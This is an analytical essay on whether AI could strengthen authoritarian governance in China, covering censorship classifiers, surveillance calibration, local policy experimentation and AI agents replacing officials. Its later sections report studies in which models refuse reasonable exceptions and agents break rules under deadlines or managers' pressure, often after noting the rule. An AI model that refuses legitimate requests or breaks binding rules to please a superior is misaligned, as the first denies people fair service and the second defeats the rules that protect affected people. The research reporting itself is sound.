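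In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang used 10 million Weibo posts to test a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity. The model became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people say things they had previously kept to themselves. Training it on more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

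Twitter can fill only part of the gap. Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms, and that companies still need human reviewers for ambiguous posts. Yang was testing whether a model could recognise a forbidden post, which is easier than forecasting unrest. Today's large language models are trained on far more uncensored text than a classifier trained on Weibo, so they can probably decode more of the puns, but they still have no access to complaints that nobody wrote down.

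### Ten threats among a million people

Monitoring individuals is hard for a different reason than monitoring cities, because very few people are planning unrest. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold for raising an alert. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, whose treatment may cause the anger the state fears. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms, but the system then misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

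They imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right 99 per cent of the time about both groups, it flags

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 real threats

and

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent people.

Only about one in a thousand of the 10,000 people flagged is a threat. Police can investigate all of them, which is expensive and causes much resentment, or ignore the alerts and waste the money spent on monitoring.

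Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma, because threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials and vendors distort the data. They see the results in China's habit of tightening controls and then abruptly loosening them, as when it abandoned zero-COVID. That example fits poorly, since the government was reversing a health policy, not adjusting a system for finding dissidents.

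### Would better AI remove the dilemma?

The rarity of threats is a weaker obstacle than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. Although more computing power cannot change the number of threats, better evidence can lower the error rate. Suppose the police run a second check on everyone the first one flagged, and then a third on those who remain. If each check is right 99 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, each extra check will clear about 99 per cent of the people still wrongly flagged.

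| Checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 |

The extra checks also need not create the backlog that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect from human review, because a language model can read 10,000 files quickly. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to more reading. The strike alarm was wrong about 900 times for every success and would still have taken few resources to run.

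In practice the errors will often be related. A labour lawyer talks to angry workers all day, so the lawyer's messages, travel and contacts will all look suspicious. If 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent people are in the same position, further checks on the same kinds of evidence will never clear them.

Online monitoring may miss organisers who leave their phones at home and plan in person. If police act only on people flagged by three independent checks, and each check catches 70 per cent of such organisers, they will catch between three and four in ten. Police could lower the threshold to find the rest, but would then flag more innocent people.

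Some threats also form only after the system has checked for them. A tenant who has never thought of protesting may join a crowd tomorrow because of something that happens tonight. If the police detain everyone the system flags, they never learn which of those people would have stayed at home. The innocent people in custody are then counted as correct predictions, and the model repeats its mistakes.

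### What an official can hear

Local officials learn things that people would not post online. Their informants among retirees and former protest leaders can report what relatives say over dinner. An official can also ask follow-up questions, and may know that one worker threatens to strike every month while another has never complained before, a difference that online monitoring would miss if it only counted their posts.

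The same official may have good reasons not to warn his superiors. A warning would draw their attention to a problem that he may expect to settle quietly with cash, and if no protest follows, he may look alarmist.

Local officials who receive alerts from monitoring software worry about promotion, so they may not pass them on. The central government can bypass these officials by reading social media itself, since national authorities regulate the platforms while local leaders control the local press. It would see many complaints without knowing which ones matter, but it could still use them to check on its officials. If posts about unpaid wages multiply in a county whose officials report no labour trouble, the centre can send an inspector there. County officials who expect this have less to gain from hiding problems.

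### Was there a warning in November 2022?

Anger over China's lockdowns was visible well before crowds gathered in late November 2022. That October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The movement grew over months despite heavy censorship and surveillance, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

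It is not publicly known what the monitoring companies told the leadership, or whether anyone passed on a clear warning. The centre lifted most controls only after the protests, so the leaders may never have received a warning, or they may have dismissed one, as the leadership dismissed Peng Dehuai's in 1959.

No analysis of posts could have predicted the apartment fire in Urumqi that set off the protests, and the protesters' blank sheets of paper had no words for keyword software to detect. Monitoring had a better chance of detecting the months of frustration beforehand. A report on that frustration would have been more useful to the centre than the time and place of a demonstration, which local police could break up themselves, because only the centre could end zero-COVID.

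## Does policy experimentation need officials who are free to improvise?

A warning of unrest may show the centre that a policy is failing, but not what to replace it with. Since the late 1970s, China's leaders have often found a replacement in a district that had already tried it, sometimes against orders. Officials need discretion to run such experiments, but they also use it to make the results look better than they are.

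### From a local trial to a national rule

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann (2008), in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, writes that China's method makes local initiative legitimate while the centre keeps ultimate control. Typically, a local government first tries a new rule to solve a problem of its own. If senior leaders like the result, a central ministry publishes guidelines and names trial sites, known as experimentation points. Each site writes its own trial plan. The ministry may add sites in later waves, present the best as models for others, and finally turn the rule into national policy. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, note that the centre rarely cancels a failed trial and usually just stops adding sites.

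Local initiative seldom gets far without a patron. Heilmann (2009) writes in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* that senior leaders can protect or stop an inventive official, depending on how useful the results look to them. He thinks openness to local ideas set China apart from the Soviet Union, whose top-heavy system never had it.

Policy experimentation can be slow and wasteful. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, China experimented repeatedly with the finances and organisation of state-owned companies but left their privileges alone. Heilmann argues that the trials still taught officials what reform would involve, and that officials used this knowledge when the Asian financial crisis and talks on joining the World Trade Organization forced bigger changes.

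Yuen Yuen Ang, another political scientist, calls it "directed improvisation" when the centre sets objectives and lets ministries and local governments experiment with ways to meet them. Yasuda, in *Explaining Policy Failure in China*, finds that this approach seems to work less well in complex sectors. Such improvisation is legal because the centre has left the means open. Household farming was riskier when it began, because the centre had forbidden it.

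### How household farming became legal

Under collective farming, villagers worked together and received a fixed allotment of grain. The party had rejected the old idea of letting each family farm its own plot. Farmers in several provinces tried it in the 1950s, and the eastern province of Anhui had "responsibility fields" in 1961, according to JPRS's *Mao's Legacy in Anhui Rural Reform 1978-80* (1989), a translation of Chinese reportage.

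In 1978 a severe drought hit Anhui, and 18 households in the village of Xiaogang divided the work among themselves. That December the party's Central Committee let groups of farmers take responsibility for production, but still prohibited individual households from doing so.

In April 1979 the county party secretary came to Xiaogang to investigate rumours and chose not to enforce the ban, according to The World of Chinese's *The Xiaogang Experiment* (2020). His decision gave the farmers time to bring in a harvest. In 1980 Wan Li, Anhui's party secretary, visited and praised them, and Deng Xiaoping dismissed worries that household farming would harm the collective economy. In a summary reproduced in China Daily (2016), Wan Li openly said that Anhui had broken the restriction on household quotas. The centre made the system official in 1982.

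Crop output rose by nearly half between 1978 and 1987. Household farming contributed to the rise, but so did the state's decision in 1979 to pay more for grain. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2024) finds a similar pattern across many reforms. Changes that began from below were associated with faster productivity growth, while changes from above were associated with faster capital accumulation.

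Leaders had known about household farming for decades, but the centre had forbidden anyone to gather the evidence that the rule-breakers in Anhui provided. But the village of Xiaogang is famous because its experiment succeeded. Officials who ignored a rule and made things worse had good reason to keep quiet, so the famous cases probably overstate how often rule-breaking helps.

### How ambition biases the trials

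Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to study 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent became national policy. Local trials that never won central approval do not appear in the data, so Xiaogang in 1979 would have been missing.

The national planning commission says trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. But in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places left out. A trial of carbon-emissions trading that began in 2011, for example, took place in five big cities and two provinces, all among the most developed. The bias was slightly stronger for simple experiments, so even if rich places are better at running complicated ones, that does not explain the pattern.

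Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to politics. Officials who took part in a successful experiment were 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, and prefectures joined more experiments when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. When a new minister took office, provinces where that minister had once worked received 29 per cent more of the ministry's experiments. The central government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest, even though it particularly needs to know how people there will react to a new policy.

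Once a trial began, local governments in the trial spent about 5 per cent more on that policy area. Other places did not raise their spending like this when the policy went national.

The centre did not fully correct for such advantages. Wang and Yang show this with windfalls from land sales, which depended on a county's terrain and national interest rates, not on the policy being tried. If a county's land revenue doubled during an experiment, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. After roll-out, the average effect on economic growth was 74 per cent smaller than at the trial sites.

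Trying a policy in rich places can make it look more effective than it would be nationwide, as a reform of county finances shows. From 2003, some provinces managed counties directly instead of through prefectures, starting mostly with richer counties. Those counties grew faster, but poorer ones did worse, and Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform to the whole country would have had no net effect. The trial eventually covered 1,246 counties, including many poor ones, and ended in 2015 without becoming national policy.

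A biased trial is still useful for rejecting policies, because a policy that fails in a rich district with extra money will probably fail elsewhere too. Success in such a trial is a much less reliable reason to adopt a policy.

### Top-level design

After taking power in late 2012, Xi Jinping promoted "top-level design", in which the centre draws up reforms and local governments carry them out. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Local Policymakers’ Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) describes it as an attempt to eliminate problems that local discretion causes, such as corruption and poor implementation. In 2013 Xi set up a central group to direct reform and chaired it himself.

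One measure of the change is Heilmann's estimate of the number of pilot projects in the provinces, cited in The Economist's *Pilot error*. Another comes from *Laboratories of Autocracy*, in which Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies from 2004 to 2020 through millions of government documents and found that 82 per cent had begun locally.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial pilot projects (Heilmann) | About 500 in 2010 | About 70 in 2016 |
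| New experiments by central ministries (Wang and Yang) | 76 in 2013 | Just over half as many in 2020 |
| Share of prefectures' policies with central backing (Luo and colleagues) | About 30% before 2013 | 42% by 2020 |
| Prefectures adopting a typical central policy within three years (Luo and colleagues) | About 10 before 2013 | Nearly three times as many |
| Prefectures adopting a typical local policy within three years (Luo and colleagues) | About 5 before 2013 | About 5 |

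Local governments also began to copy central documents more closely instead of adapting them. But most policies in an average prefecture still had no central backing in 2020, and local inventions spread about as widely as before. ChinaFile's *What Does Xi Jinping’s Top-Down Leadership Mean for Innovation in China?* therefore went too far in arguing that top-level design had ended local experimentation.

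Heffer and Schubert (2023), in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, doubt that experimentation has necessarily declined. They studied two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment and conclude that experimentation has turned from a choice into an obligation. Heilmann has called recent experimentation "forced and feigned". Heffer and Schubert's two cases cannot outweigh the national counts, but they suggest that such counts may include trials that officials run only because they must.

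Fear may explain part of the decline. The Economist notes that people harmed by a reform can retaliate by accusing the official behind it of corruption. Luo and colleagues found that inventive officials were no more likely than others to face a corruption investigation, either before or after 2013. Fear could still have contributed, because officials who felt vulnerable may have stopped experimenting.

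The evidence for a change in rewards is better. Before 2013, prefecture leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on policy innovation were about 8 per cent more likely to win promotion. That advantage then disappeared, and leaders who quickly adopted central policies gained a similar one. Reorganisation also contributed. Wang and Yang found that the ministries that took control of their local branches' staff and budgets from local governments ran fewer experiments afterwards.

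The counts stop in 2020, but later central rules suggest the same trend, such as the April 2026 catalogue of what agencies may put on a credit record. In a summary of their study, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) estimate that central industrial policies fit local conditions 18 to 22 per cent less well than local policies do. They cite wind farms in provinces with little wind as an example, and estimate that such mismatches cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output in total.

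That estimate needs some caution. Luo and colleagues judge fit by a district's existing suppliers and past private investment, so a policy meant to start a new industry there will score badly. They also calculated fit from national statistics and company records. A computer in Beijing could do the same, so this advantage of local policymaking does not depend on local knowledge.

### Drawing districts by lot

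If software applied the rules, as it already does for some permits, the centre could change a rule in districts drawn by lot and compare them with the rest. Suppose 30 per cent of counties are rich, and a new rule raises income by 2 per cent in rich counties but lowers it by 1 per cent in the others. If 80 per cent of the trial sites are rich, the average result is

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = a gain of 1.4 per cent.

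Across all counties, the average result would be

0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = a loss of 0.1 per cent.

A lottery that included enough counties would come close to the second figure, because land windfalls and ambitious leaders would tend to even out between the counties with the new rule and those without it. The centre could also see that the rule helped only rich counties, and use it only there.

A lottery does not stop local leaders from providing extra staff and subsidies during the trial, while the centre is watching, even if software treats applicants the same way before and after roll-out. They could also falsify the results unless the centre measured them independently. National leaders would have to accept the draw, since a minister who wants to favour a particular province can override a computer.

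Automation could also spread good rules faster. Luo and colleagues found that prefectures whose leaders were rivals for promotion tended not to copy each other. Their example is Beijing's refusal to adopt Shanghai's widely praised auctions of car licence plates. Software doesn't compete for promotion, and the central government could install a successful rule in every similar city at once.

### Where would new options come from?

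A lottery can only compare options that somebody has proposed, and Heilmann considers finding those options the most uncertain and demanding part of policymaking. Many local inventions did not require breaking a rule. For example, Zhejiang introduced a system for disposing of household waste in 2006, other provinces and cities copied it, and the centre adopted it in 2010. An automated state could keep this source of ideas by letting local governments propose changes to the software.

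Officials who are free to improvise still need a reason to do so. Luo and colleagues compared officials who moved between prefectures and found that the official in charge explained five times as much of the variation in innovation as the prefecture did. When the leader of the prefecture where a policy began left office, the rate at which others adopted it fell by about 42 per cent. If automation leaves local leaders with little to decide or take credit for, fewer of them will invent and promote new policies.

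Automation would hinder illicit trials more. With satellite images and digital harvest records, a system enforcing the ban on household farming could have detected Xiaogang's divided fields and reported them to the province. The county secretary could not then have pretended to see nothing. A computer could easily have listed household farming as an option, since Anhui had tried it in 1961, but testing it would have required permission from leaders who had just renewed the ban.

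Researchers could test whether machines can supply new policy options by training a model only on texts from before 2005, asking it for policies suited to particular prefectures, and counting how many resemble successful policies later invented locally. A trial in real districts would be more convincing. The centre could randomly assign some districts to try the model's proposals and others to try proposals from local officials, then compare the results several years later, after any extra trial money had run out.

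If the model's proposals did as well, that would be good evidence that machines can supply ordinary policy variation. To replace what the farmers and officials of Anhui did, the model would also have to propose things that current rules forbid, and the centre would have to allow trials of some of them. Otherwise the centre could test every permitted option accurately and still not discover that one of its bans was a mistake.

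## Can language-model agents judge when to bend a rule?

The county secretary who let Xiaogang's farmers keep their illegal plots in 1979 had to recognise that the village differed from ordinary cases of rule-breaking, and then judge that an exception would do more good than enforcement. A good official must also treat other villages in the same position the same way, and refuse when someone powerful wants an exception for a bad reason. To replace him, an AI agent, meaning a language model that can take a series of actions such as reading files and issuing decisions with little supervision, would need all four abilities. Researchers have tested each ability, but mostly by giving the model invented cases with the relevant facts included, so the results do not show whether an agent could find those facts itself.

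### Noticing that a case is unusual

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models folders of records from four invented public services, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plan. Each folder contained problems an attentive employee could find, such as a review awaiting a decision or an unfairness visible only by comparing two files. In 1,800 runs with no assigned task, the models read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent.

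The agents often noticed the problems but did not work on them. When the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", which is closer to what a busy manager might write, nine of the models named at least one problem in 59 per cent of runs and worked on one in 3.1 per cent. These figures make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. In about a third of runs they wrote that they needed an instruction, but they had no way to ask anyone a question, and the test counted stopping to check first as inaction.

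Most of the ten models were also old or small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model that the researchers added for the later prompt, worked on a problem in 87 per cent of its runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. The researchers' university chose one of the least productive models as its admissions-advice assistant because none of the files that model wrote in the test were wrong or filler. A government that punishes visible mistakes might well choose the same way and get agents that do very little, like cautious officials avoiding blame.

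Some warning signs are harder to see because nothing in the file marks them as a problem. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to see whether a language model could track families' progress from caseworkers' notes. The model picked up routine progress towards a family's goals but missed developments that took a social worker's training to interpret, and those were where staff most wanted help. The team used Llama 3.1, an older model, because it could run locally and so protect privacy. A current model might do better.

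### Granting an exception that fits

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) gave ten short scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models. Each scenario stated a rule and described a case that broke it by one of six amounts. When a family's income was one dollar over the limit for welfare benefits, 79.1 per cent of people approved the benefits. People were less willing to make an exception when a case broke the rule by more. While 59.6 per cent would approve a delivery a hundredth of a mile outside a company's area, only about one in ten would approve one 15 miles outside. The models mostly refused exceptions, large or small, though Google's Gemini models were more flexible than the rest.

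The one-dollar case is weaker evidence for human discretion than it looks. Nobody needs local knowledge to see that a dollar is a small amount. If officials always approve families one dollar over the limit, they have in effect raised the limit by a dollar, and a family two dollars over has the same problem. A rule that reduced benefits gradually as income rose would solve this without any discretion. Another scenario is closer to what a good official does. A shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. Whoever wrote the rule plainly did not have such a customer in mind. In this case, 72.7 per cent of people would accept the return, but the models usually refused it.

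Two experiments with AI judges suggest that strictness can also be a virtue. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy, while GPT-4o responded to precedent, and no prompt made it behave more like the judges. But a defendant's likeability is a poor reason to change a war-crimes verdict. In the second experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, whereas the models made none, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

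*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, that compared three models with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced the law against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They could evidently do either, but an official who bends a rule has to do both at once, finding a fair result that departs from the rule no more than necessary. A model that applies only the law or only fairness, depending on its instructions, also gives great power to whoever writes them, since a single sentence could turn a whole welfare office from strict to lenient.

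The newest models in these tests of exceptions date from early 2026. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a model to help write 1,290 requests from people who wanted to get round a rule. In most of the requests, the rule was unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception. The 18 model versions they tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, declined to help with 75.4 per cent of these requests. The models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 per cent of cases, but many of them still refused.

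The models distinguished somewhat between sound and bad rules, since they helped with only 4.2 per cent of requests to evade sound ones. Grok 4 helped people evade bad rules most often, in 58 per cent of cases, but it also helped them evade a third of the sound ones, so it was more lenient but not a much better judge. Advising someone on how to evade a rule differs from waiving it as an official, and the same models might waive rules more readily. They were most willing to help when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, and an autocratic government would want to remove that tendency before using them.

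### Deciding like cases alike

In St. Louis, charities and public agencies have more homeless households than places to offer them. For *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) took real questionnaires from these households and asked a model to compare them in pairs and pick the more vulnerable household. They combined the answers into a ranking, then repeated the process with the same model. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones 0. The correlations between runs ranged from 0.48 down to 0.03, so in the worst case a young person's place in the queue would depend almost entirely on which run the agency used.

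That result comes from two small models, which the team could run without sending private data to an outside company. Each run also compared only a random sample of about 40 per cent of the possible pairs, so the sampling may explain part of the difference. On ten fixed pairs that were already public, larger models such as GPT-4 mostly gave the same answer each time.

Models have appeared more consistent in court cases. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* reports far less variation among models than among people, and *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is good evidence that models are consistent, but weaker evidence that they sentence well. A model that always passes a typical sentence will stay close to the average even if it overlooks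 the fact that makes a case different.

One likely reason for the contrast is that law and precedent narrow the possible answers in court, while the St. Louis models had no guidance on how to weigh a chronic illness against a night in a car. Model size may matter as much, and these experiments cannot separate the two effects.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that an agency needs to check for two kinds of inconsistency. A model can contradict itself within a single run by judging household A needier than B, B needier than C, and C needier than A. No ranking can respect all three judgements. A standard measure counts these loops and compares them with the largest number possible:

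consistency = 1 − (loops found ÷ most loops possible).

Among five households there can be at most five loops, so a model that produces one loop scores 0.8. A perfect score does not mean that the ranking is stable. A clerk who ranked the households at random each morning and kept to that order all day would score perfectly, but his rankings would be worthless. The agency therefore also has to compare rankings from different runs. In tests on homeless households and emergency patients, Llama contradicted itself least within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs. Neither check would detect a model that ranked the same group too low every time.

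### One mistake in every district

Suppose 2,000 county offices each have an official who mishandles one in ten kinds of unusual case, and the kinds vary from official to official. About 200 officials will wrongly refuse a benefit to a widow with an odd pension record. If all the offices instead use one model with the same error rate, widows like her will either get the benefit in every county or be refused it in every county.

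The total number of errors may be the same, but a single model's errors are harder to discover and escape. The widow cannot point to a neighbouring county that decided correctly, and an appeal may not help. Two officials with unrelated blind spots will both get her case wrong only once in a hundred times, but if the same model hears the appeal, it will probably repeat the mistake. But once somebody finds the error, the centre can correct it in every county at once.

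*BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients and need permission for steps such as scheduling care or releasing records. Models missed a permission in 256 combinations of a model and a simulated case. In 68 per cent of these, the same kind of failure occurred in two or more runs. In seven hard cases, almost all the agents missed the same permission. A government that bought several different models as a safeguard would therefore get less protection than it would if their blind spots were unrelated.

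Different models can also disagree sharply on matters of principle. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions, in which five models advised whether to break a contract for a better deal if the other side would be fully compensated. When the prompt assigned no special role, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. Every model correctly worked out when breaking the contract would pay, so they probably differed in how much weight they gave to keeping a promise. A ministry that installs one of these models in every office is therefore setting national legal policy, perhaps without realising it.

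### Who can talk an agent out of a rule?

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and suppliers with the right certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across different wordings of the regulation and fines, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time.

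Those totals understate how law-abiding the models were, because one of the wordings described the regulation as not mandatory. When the instructions plainly said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96 and 83 per cent of runs. But adding a small and unlikely fine to that wording cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 100 to 34 per cent, apparently because the model began to treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

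The researchers tested pressure from inside the company with a softer wording, which said that the regulation existed but didn't order anyone to follow it. A manager's blanket permission to use any supplier cut compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of cutting costs left compliance at 4 per cent or less in five models. An urgent deadline lowered compliance the most, to 9 per cent or less in all twelve models when the fine was small. Adding an order to obey the law whatever the user asked raised compliance under many kinds of pressure, but only Qwen 3.5 fully withstood the deadline.

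In 96 per cent of violations, the agent mentioned the regulation while recommending an action that broke it. An auditor who read the logs would therefore catch most violations, a larger share than auditors can expect to catch when officials take bribes. The logs are less useful if the person reading them is the manager who pressured the agent.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3. They built 97 office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying a bill without a required signature or writing to customers who had asked not to be contacted. The person assigning the task had no authority to waive the rule. Agents told to keep going until the job was done broke the rule in 8.5 per cent of runs when that person had stated it, and in 43.6 per cent when it appeared in an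 internal document. The agents had nearly always read the rule, and in 87 of 98 such violations that the researchers examined, the agent had written it down before breaking it.

When the rule was in a document, models' violation rates ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Yet gpt-oss-120b had been among the most compliant models in the purchasing experiment, where the regulation was part of its instructions. A government that tested an agent under one arrangement could easily be wrong about how it would behave under another.

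### Strict with applicants, pliable with superiors

Models that refuse benefits to a family one dollar over the limit will set aside an environmental law to meet a manager's deadline. Much of the explanation is that in both situations the model follows the instructions of whoever set the task. The benefits limit is part of those instructions, while the environmental law gets in the way of what the manager has asked for. The office tasks are the best evidence for this, because Lee and colleagues changed only where the rule appeared and the violation rate changed fivefold.

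This does not explain everything, since the people in Pattison and colleagues' cases gave their instructions directly and were still refused. But they openly asked for help breaking a rule. Open defiance also worked less well than a deadline in the purchasing experiment. OpenAI's model still chose a certified supplier 67 per cent of the time when an employee wrote "I know what the regulation says, I'm making the call", against 9 per cent under a deadline. Models seem more likely to refuse a request that sounds like rule-breaking than one that mentions only a goal the rule obstructs.

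Suppose a farmer asks a land office's agent to waive a missed filing date because floods had closed the road. The agent will probably refuse. Local leaders in an autocracy already govern largely by setting goals, and the county leader then tells the same agent to clear the farmer's land by Friday. The law entitles the farmer to a hearing first, but it is in a document with hundreds of others, and if the leader doesn't mention it, the agent may skip the hearing. Some rules would still go unenforced, but only when that benefited superiors. Xiaogang's county secretary, by contrast, spared villagers from a rule that his own superiors had made.

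Human officials also yield to superiors, as they did in Zhengzhou when two senior officials wanted depositors' health codes turned red. Neither experiment on pressure tested people in the same way, so agents may be no more likely to yield than the staff they would replace. But some officials stall or leak, like those in Changxing who opposed redistricting, and a county leader has to take that into account.

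The centre could use the agents' obedience to constrain local leaders by writing national law into every agent's instructions and preventing counties from changing those instructions. An agent would then have a stronger reason to insist on the farmer's hearing, but a county would also find it harder to spare people from a bad national rule.

### What training can change

Training can remove much of the models' strictness. Before any extra training, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. DiSorbo and colleagues trained it further on yes-or-no answers from their 303 participants, which reduced the gap to 29.3 points. Training it on written explanations from just 50 people reduced the gap to 15.9 points, and to 23.6 in scenarios that the training had not covered. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved about as much, though yes-or-no answers worked slightly better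 for it than explanations. Changing the instructions helped far less than training. Asking models to apply an ethical theory had little effect, and asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step narrowed its gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 points.

The agents also seem to give way to pressure more from habit than from misunderstanding, since they often wrote down the rule they were about to break. The order to obey the law whatever the user asked raised Grok's compliance by an average of 76 points across nine kinds of pressure, but raised an older GLM model's by only 7. When an agent misreads a caseworker's notes or invents a budget figure, the cause is more likely to be limited ability. Stronger models may avoid these errors, but retraining a model to be more lenient would not fix them.

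None of the experiments on exceptions included the strongest models of late 2026, and the most recent experiment on pressure covered only models that anyone can download. The researchers also did not give agents and experienced local officials the same real cases and follow what happened to the people concerned. That would be the most useful test, because an agent that agrees with 303 members of the American public may still misjudge cases in a village.

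An autocracy that wanted to train its agents in discretion would also need good examples. Many of its officials' most useful exceptions were improper, such as paying strikers more than the law allowed, and an official who explained one in writing would create evidence against himself. The exceptions that China's agencies formally approve and record are safer to collect, but a model trained on them would learn which exceptions superiors accept and little about those that officials had to hide.

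## Could AI agents gather the local knowledge that officials hold?

Most tests of AI agents' judgement give the model the relevant facts. In a real township, somebody has to find those facts first, and officials know many of them only because they have lived there for years. If a government could move that knowledge into a computer, it would have much less reason to leave decisions to local officials.

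### When knowledge cannot leave the manager's head

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn Hayek's case for local decisions into an economic model of a headquarters and two local managers. One of their examples is a café chain. Each café needs premises and a manager who knows what the neighbourhood likes, and the premises earn nothing without that knowledge.

No contract can specify exactly how hard a café manager should work at getting to know the neighbourhood. Her effort depends on what she expects to earn, which depends partly on what she would have left if she fell out with headquarters. If she owns the café, she can carry on alone and still profit from what she has learned. If headquarters owns it, she would have nowhere to use her knowledge after a falling-out, so she has less reason to acquire it. Owning the café gives headquarters no extra reason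 to invest either, because it cannot run the café without her. She should therefore control the café as long as the knowledge stays in her head.

AI can change this by codifying what she knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe software that makes old records searchable, extracts skills from transcripts of experts at work, and finds patterns no person could. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales data. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the café, it can also gain by running the cafés together.

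Whether it should do so depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value, between 0 and 1, that she could realise without headquarters. The model's rule for dividing profits gives a weight of one-sixth to what she and headquarters could earn as a pair, and one-half to what she could earn alone. Central control therefore gives her more reason to work if

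λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could realise half the value alone, λ must exceed 2.5, but any coordination gain is enough if she could achieve nothing alone. Central control also gives headquarters more reason to invest, so centralisation can be better even below this threshold.

A headquarters that has all the knowledge may still be unable to process it. If it can follow only K of N local units, and the units are alike, the condition becomes

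λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If there are 2,000 counties, each with α at one-half, a centre that can follow 200 of them needs a coordination gain of about 15, while one that can follow all of them needs about 1.5. AI lowers this barrier because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up more as needed.

A county cannot break with the capital and carry on alone, so α is probably lower for a county than for a café, and a lower α favours central control. But sales data record customers' tastes whether or not the shopkeeper cooperates, while much of what a county official knows about his own mistakes will reach a database only if he enters it. The model also ranks arrangements by the total value they produce, whereas a ruler may centralise to gain control even when this reduces total value, as Stalin did with the collective farms.

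### The case for staying local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons decisions could stay local. People still read faces and voices better than machines do, and often cope better with rare situations where there is little data. Distance delays messages, which matters in combat or on Mars. Even a network of machines cannot plan for every contingency, so local agents may need some authority. Laws may require a human to decide, and people may prefer a human in some roles, such as judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to need human help in fewer and fewer cases, though they think local decisions may work better in turbulent times.

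Delay hardly matters for a pension or a permit. Laws that require human decisions offer little protection where the ruler can change them. Rare situations are a more serious obstacle for an autocracy, because the problems it most needs to hear about, such as a new disease, may not resemble anything in its records.

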